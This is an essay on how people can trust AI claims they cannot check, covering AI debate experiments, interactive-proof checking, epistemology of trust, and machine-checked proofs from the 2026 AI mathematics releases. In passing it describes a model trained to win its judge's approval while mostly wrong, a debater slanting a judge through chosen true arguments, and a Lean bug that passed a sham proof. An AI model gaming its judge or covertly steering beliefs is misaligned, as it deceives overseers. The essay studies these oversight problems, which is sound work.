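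*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an existing version of debate for questions in which some steps depend on human judgment. At each step, A states how likely people are to say yes, and B can stop the debate if it thinks the figure is wrong. The judge then collects many human judgments about the disputed step and ignores the other steps. This works only if small errors at each step can't change the final answer much.

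### Debate as a source of reward

In early experiments, debaters often had evidence that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see. It helped more than consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that debate had helped partly by passing quotations to the judge. Other experiments in 2024, in which the judge could see everything, found smaller benefits or none.

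Elasky and colleagues tested this harder situation in May 2026. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then read the problem and the exchange and labelled the solution right or wrong. Developers could use such labels as rewards, so their accuracy matters. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, and the researchers could check the solutions automatically.

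They scored the judges with a measure that counts performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the solution themselves. The table compares debate with consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
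|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. In the three pairings that improved, judges became less likely to approve wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly more likely to reject right ones. (With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points.)

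Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairings also checked less after hearing the critic, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony. The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment also can't show how much each one matters.

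Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. The improvement therefore looks more like the ordinary benefit of a competent second opinion, and can't be due to the debaters narrowing their dispute round by round, as they do with the invoices. The judge gets a reason to believe the verdict, but that reason depends on the assumptions that the critic is better informed than she is and that she checks its claims. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model on these labels, so they leave open whether the labels would stay accurate once a model had learned what the critic and the judge let through.

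Debate can also influence a judge in ways that the verdict doesn't reveal. A debater can usually win with any of several accurate arguments. In September 2026 Holland and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a debater can choose among these arguments to convey something beyond the question in dispute and still win. For example, suppose two systems debate whether a bridge is safe, and it isn't. The system arguing that it's unsafe could take all its examples of bad workmanship from one contractor, even though others were just as careless. The judge would reach the right verdict about the bridge but form an unfair opinion of the contractor.

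Holland and colleagues don't show that this leads a judge to a wrong verdict on the question itself, and they report no experiment. They argue that a guarantee about the verdict doesn't cover everything else the judge comes to believe. They suggest having the opposing system look for a persistent slant over many rounds, which would limit the problem but make more work for the judge. The same gap separates narrow from broad truthfulness, since a standard that prohibits falsehoods doesn't restrict which truths a system selects.

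### Two error rates

Debate needs two systems, but a person usually has one chatbot and can only question it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when questioning is enough. They borrow interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering challenges the prover can't predict. Computer scientists normally assume that the verifier makes no mistakes, but here the verifier is a person who might make some.

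Two errors are possible: she may accept a false claim or reject a true one. She puts a series of challenges to the system, rejects the claim if it fails any check, and accepts it after a fixed number of passes. Three quantities determine the error rates:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes one check, if she carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries out a check correctly.
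- a is the lowest chance that an honest system gives her an adequate answer.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she gets wrong. Its chance of passing a single check is then at most 1 − c(1 − q), so after n checks

P(she accepts a false claim) ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

P(she accepts a true claim) ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

Both figures fall as n rises. More checks protect her better against false claims, but they also make it more likely that someone's mistake will cause a true claim to fail. The upper limit on accepting false claims holds even if the system is trying to deceive her and adapts its answers to her questions, but the guarantee for true claims requires an honest system.

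Multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, shows how this can work. To check that A times B equals C, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns reveal the error, so q is 1/2. A verifier who runs five checks without making a mistake would accept a wrong C at most one time in 32.

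Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand. They wanted the verifier to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The five checks met both targets, with guarantees of 3.3% and 91.1%. Multiplying by hand missed the first target, with 6.2% and 93.8%, because a tired person makes mistakes in a long calculation. But they assumed the figures for human error instead of measuring them. When they halved the assumed difficulty of the long calculation, multiplying by hand also met both targets.

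The method does much worse on another of their examples, in which an organiser checks an AI-generated conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks only one, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the problem. With 90% reliability per check, the organiser would need more than 300 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. By then (ac)ⁿ is practically zero, so the formula no longer gives any real assurance that she will accept a good one. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements, which would take fewer checks.

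A 5% chance of accepting a false claim also doesn't mean that 5% of accepted claims are false. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, a verifier with the target rates could accept 45 of the false ones and 90 of the 100 true ones, so a third of the claims she accepts would be false. To know how far to trust an accepted claim, she also needs some idea of how often the system is right.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of the 47 answers that Sonnet 4.6 got wrong (15%) and 101 of the 151 it got right (67%), counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On 513 questions from a harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance there was no reason to believe an answer. Haiku chose its own questions and ran no checks with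 a known chance of exposing an error, so the formulas don't apply to these results. No people took part, and it is still unknown whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough.

Where the formulas do apply, they give the judge a limit on how often she will be fooled, which a probe or a critic cannot. The limit depends on someone knowing in advance how likely each check is to expose a false claim. The organiser knows this because she has a complete list of requirements and can compare the schedule with fixed records. If the records are wrong, a schedule can pass every check and still book a speaker for a time when she is on a plane. The owner of the vault has no such list, and no check of the footage has a known chance of exposing a picture that nobody can detect.

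## Relying on claims that nobody has checked or understood

Even if no check would expose a theft, the owner of the vault may have other grounds for trusting her system. What those grounds could be depends on why she can't check. An uncheckable claim is one that no member of a community can at present test directly, and there are at least four reasons why a claim might be uncheckable:

- It costs too much to check. A lawyer could check any one of 40,000 contract summaries that an AI system has written, but she couldn't check them all.
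- Only a machine can check it. Someone who read a line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to get through the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Riemann proof.
- Only a later outcome can check it. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can work out today whether there will be one, but anyone standing there on the day will see it.
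- Nobody will ever be able to check it, as with the number of people in the room above the shop in 1820.

Better tools can make a claim easier to check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote it out in eleven days.

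People can also make a claim uncheckable by withholding the evidence. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians, however skilled, could not check the claim.

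### Taking each other's word

Scientists already accept results that no single person can verify. The American philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) with a 99-author physics paper that measured how long certain short-lived particles last. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then analysed the results, which included 2.5 million photographs. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

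Hardwig asked who, in that case, knows how long the particles last. If knowing something requires having the evidence oneself, no single author knows it, and perhaps only the group does. Otherwise, a person can know something by relying on evidence that only other people have. Both conclusions sound odd, but Hardwig thought we have to accept one of them unless we deny that such research produces knowledge. He also concluded that trusting an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, because a layperson will usually weigh the evidence badly.

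In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig considered what supports scientists' trust in each other's results. Scientists tend to mention peer review and replication, but reviewers seldom see the raw data, and researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment. A physicist who accepts a colleague's figure therefore relies on that colleague to be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of her knowledge. Hardwig concluded that much of scientific knowledge rests on the character of scientists.

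Character is only part of the explanation, because rival laboratories gain by exposing one another's mistakes, and a false result often causes trouble for people who build on it. But correction can be slow. In the early 1980s mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry. The proof was more than 10,000 pages long and had about a hundred authors. One part was incomplete, and other mathematicians relied on the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004.

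In both of these examples, somebody understood each part of the work, and a doubter could in principle have found that person and asked. No human understands the unreadable proof well enough to answer such questions, and an AI system has no career to lose if it is wrong. Trust in its proof therefore has to rest on how often the system is right, or on a check that doesn't require understanding, rather than on character or on many people who each understood a part.

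### Justification from a reliable source

Goldman's reliabilism is the theory that best fits the first option. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) he proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Most people recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they went by. According to Goldman, their belief is still justified because face recognition is usually right. By the same reasoning, a source that is usually right can justify a belief even if nobody can follow an argument for it.

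Goldman's reliabilism explains justification in terms of truth, reversing the approach of Peirce and Putnam, because a process's reliability depends on the share of its results that are true. Having its answers accepted does not make a source reliable. Zhou's trained model satisfied its judge about 94% of the time, but only about 20% of its answers were correct, so it was a very poor source by Goldman's standard.

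In Goldman's original theory, a believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that such a power exists. Norman suddenly believes, correctly, that the President is in New York, but it still seems unreasonable for him to believe it. Anyone who shares that reaction will want evidence that a source is reliable before relying on it, and so will most communities deciding whether to rely on an AI system.

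A track record can provide this evidence. Goldman used the eclipse example in a later article, "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), to show how people who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still assess the expert. If a woman has watched an astronomer's last fifty predictions come true, she has a good reason to believe the next one, even if she can't do the calculations.

### What a clean record shows

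Suppose people check 300 of a system's answers, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the system's error rate is e and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of such a record is

(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

For an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So if the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20. Statisticians describe this by saying that the error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely people thought that was beforehand.)

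As a rule of thumb, if n checked answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 checked answers with no errors. A single error among 300 answers raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation applies only to claims of the same kind as the ones people checked. The lawyer can meet this condition by choosing 300 of her 40,000 summaries at random, checking them against the contracts, and applying the result to the rest. If she found no errors in the sample, nearly 400 summaries could still be wrong, but she would know roughly how much risk she was taking.

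A system's track record on predictions grows only as the outcomes become known. By the time 300 thirty-year forecasts can be checked, the developer will probably have replaced the system that made them. If nobody can ever check claims of a certain kind, any track record must come from other claims, which may be easier to get right.

Suppose people can check 900 of every 1,000 answers, and 0.1% of those are wrong, while 40% of the remaining 100 are wrong. A random sample of 300 checkable answers will contain no errors about 74% of the time. People would then conclude that the error rate is below 1%. That would be correct for the checkable answers, but about 4% of all answers would be wrong, nearly all of them among those that nobody can check.

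There are several reasons to expect a difference like this. Claims that people can't check are often harder, and systems make more mistakes near the limit of their ability. Developers can reward correctness only where someone can establish it, and elsewhere they may have to reward approval. The human simulator in the vault example gives the right answer in every case that people can label correctly. Finally, people may see only the answers that a company decided to publish.

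None of this proves that a system is less reliable on uncheckable claims. People often rely on a track record in cases they haven't tested. Someone who has tested a thermometer between 0 and 100 degrees can reasonably trust it at 101, because she knows how it works and has no reason to think anything changes at 100. But people rarely understand how an AI system works well enough to say where its reliability ends.

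### Checking a proof by machine

Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof without anyone having to understand it. Philosophers began arguing about this in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that if it did, it could be made smaller and still need five colours, so no such map exists. But this second step took over a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could check it by hand.

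In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always required a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it and see that it worked. Nobody had done this for the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians accepted the theorem partly because they believed a machine had run correctly, and this belief rested on experience, like a physicist's trust in an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what "proof" means.

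Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars. Simon proves many results that his colleagues can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs, he says, are too long for them, and they start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. An appeal to a computer has the same form, although Tymoczko allowed that there was better evidence for trusting computers than for trusting Simon.

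Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians survey proofs to check them, and that a new way of checking doesn't change what a proof is. Surveyability also doesn't seem to guarantee that a proof is correct. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that any mathematician could read, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. But Tymoczko seems right that trust in a machine check rests partly on experience. In 2005 Georges Gonthier reduced this reliance on experience by having a general-purpose proof checker verify the whole argument, including the computer's part.

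Lean works similarly. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. But Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean mark a sham proof as checked. The best protection is to use several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

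The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof in this way. Two of the checkers they used come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute hidden code. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This matters because Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so anybody could "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis by adding it as an axiom.

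A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people intended, as Lean's manual warns. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is about powers greater than 2. If someone typing it into Lean accidentally required the power to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet that condition and the statement would be trivially true. Lean would then accept a valid proof, a few lines long, that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

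To rule out such a mistake in the Riemann case, the communities compared Alpöge's theorem with an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that they matched. As a result, people needed to trust only a short statement, the definitions behind it and a few checking programs, rather than Claude or 17 million lines of code.

Checking a proof also doesn't explain why the theorem holds, which was already clear before AI systems wrote proofs. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

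### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, OpenAI released far more mathematics than people could quickly read, and a machine had checked only some of the results.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that they do. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean.

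Mathematicians generally accepted the result within two weeks because the Lean code compiled, as Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University explained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He added that the paper "doesn't teach us much" in its current form. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof.

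A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the original paper sometimes makes stronger claims than the Lean code proves. One example is an estimate in a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the main result. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The community has good evidence for the theorem, but the paper is the only explanation written for people, and a reader who works through it to understand why the theorem holds may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

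The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for this problem, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. They had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

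OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Within a day the company withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair their proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

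Three divided by 722 is not an error rate, because three is only the number of manuscripts that OpenAI found bad enough to withdraw in a day. The manuscripts also depend on one another, and one wrong sign invalidated three of them, so they are not 722 independent tests.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. A false result can't get a valid Lean proof, so the verified results would be correct however unreliable the model was, and they can't serve as a track record for the rest. The unverified results may even have a higher error rate than the full set. If 90 of 100 results are correct and Lean verifies 42 of those, the other 58 include all ten errors, so about 17% of them are wrong, compared with 10% of the original hundred.

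Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. That would give people a better idea of how often the model succeeds. To estimate how often it wrongly classifies an attempt as successful, they would also need to know how many of its failed attempts at first looked like proofs.

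Few mathematicians could check the rest by reading. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said that their publication began a new era in mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

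The Riemann proof, which came six weeks later, has been checked much better. Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct, even though Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand it himself. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Hindustan Times reports that Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

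By December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Conrad and Calegari agree about the evidence but disagree about what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Almost everyone already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, and Maynard said that people had really wanted to know why it was true. The Lean check is enough for someone who wants to rely on the hypothesis in other proofs, but someone who hoped to learn new methods from the proof has only just started.

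### Verdicts on the unreadable proof

In the unreadable-proof example, an AI system asserts a conjecture and gives a proof that no mathematician can follow. The philosophers discussed so far developed their views for other cases, so their verdicts on this one must be inferred. Each verdict depends partly on whether a machine has checked the proof.

If no machine has checked the proof, Dewey would treat the conjecture as a hypothesis. Nobody has carried out a test that others could observe and repeat, so the system's announcement only gives mathematicians something to investigate, like the walker's guess that the blur is a friend. If several independent checkers have passed the proof, anyone can repeat the test, and the assertion has warranted assertibility. Why the conjecture holds would still be an open question for a separate inquiry.

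This is a sensible policy for mathematicians, but it comes with Dewey's view that untested claims are neither true nor false. If a valid proof sits on a disk for a year before anyone runs a checker on it, then on Dewey's view the conjecture becomes true on the day the checker runs, although neither the proof nor the mathematics has changed.

Davidson avoids this problem because, for him, the assertion is true or false from the start, and the checkers only give people a reason to believe it. He also held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. No mathematician can follow the steps of the proof, so her reasons for believing the assertion must be beliefs about the system's record or the checkers.

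That seems to describe her situation correctly, but it doesn't tell her what to do. Two mathematicians can agree that the conjecture is objectively true or false and still disagree about whether to build on it. Davidson could fairly answer that an account of truth was never supposed to replace evidence. Someone else would then have to choose the system's standard.

Rorty would say that whether the assertion is justified depends on the audience. Mathematicians disagree about whether a machine check is enough, and on his view, asking which side is right can only mean asking which side some better audience would agree with. Without a machine check, the assertion is justified only to people who are willing to take the system's word for it.

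There may come to be more of those people. Simon's colleagues on Mars gradually got used to accepting what he said, and each person who did so made his claims more widely justified without improving the evidence for them. Rorty's usual safeguard is that people should be willing to hear the other side. But a critic has to understand an argument to say what is wrong with it, and here nobody does. Even completely unforced agreement could therefore be worthless, because nobody was able to object.

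Under Price's norm of truth, the assertion is at fault if the conjecture is false, even if the system has a good record and everyone accepts the result. The norm matters most if a second system produces an equally unreadable proof that the conjecture is false. Mo'ans could accept that each system had met its own standards and not pursue the disagreement, whereas mathematicians would conclude that at least one proof was wrong and would have a reason to build a checker or look for a shorter argument.

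Price defends the norm by pointing to the progress people make when they argue, but this defense is weaker when no one can follow either proof and no machine can check them. People who accept the norm will then conclude that one system is wrong, but the norm won't help them find out which. Price can reply that they are still better off than the Mo'ans, since they know there is something to find out. This is true, but the benefit is much smaller than the one he claimed for ordinary disagreements.

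A reliabilist would accept the assertion if the process behind it usually gives true results. A proof that has passed several independent checkers clearly qualifies, provided that someone has confirmed the formal statement. Whether an unchecked proof qualifies depends on how reliable the system is, which raises what philosophers call the generality problem. The same assertion can be described as one of the system's answers, one of its answers in number theory, or one of its proofs that nobody can follow, and each description picks out a different process. The system might be right 99% of the time under the first description and 60% of the time under the last. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued, against reliabilism in general, that the theory gives no principled way to choose between such descriptions.

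In practice, the safest choice is the narrowest description that people can test. If the system has produced thousands of unreadable proofs, mathematicians could choose 300 at random and try to have each one translated into Lean. They would have to choose before anyone knows which proofs are easy to translate, or the sample will have the same flaw as OpenAI's 42%. They would also have to count failed translations as possible errors, since a failure might mean the proof is wrong or only that the translation was too hard. If 285 proofs passed and 15 could not be translated, between 0% and 5% of the sample would be wrong. If none could be translated, the mathematicians would have no track record for proofs of this kind, and a reliabilist who wanted evidence of reliability would have to withhold belief.
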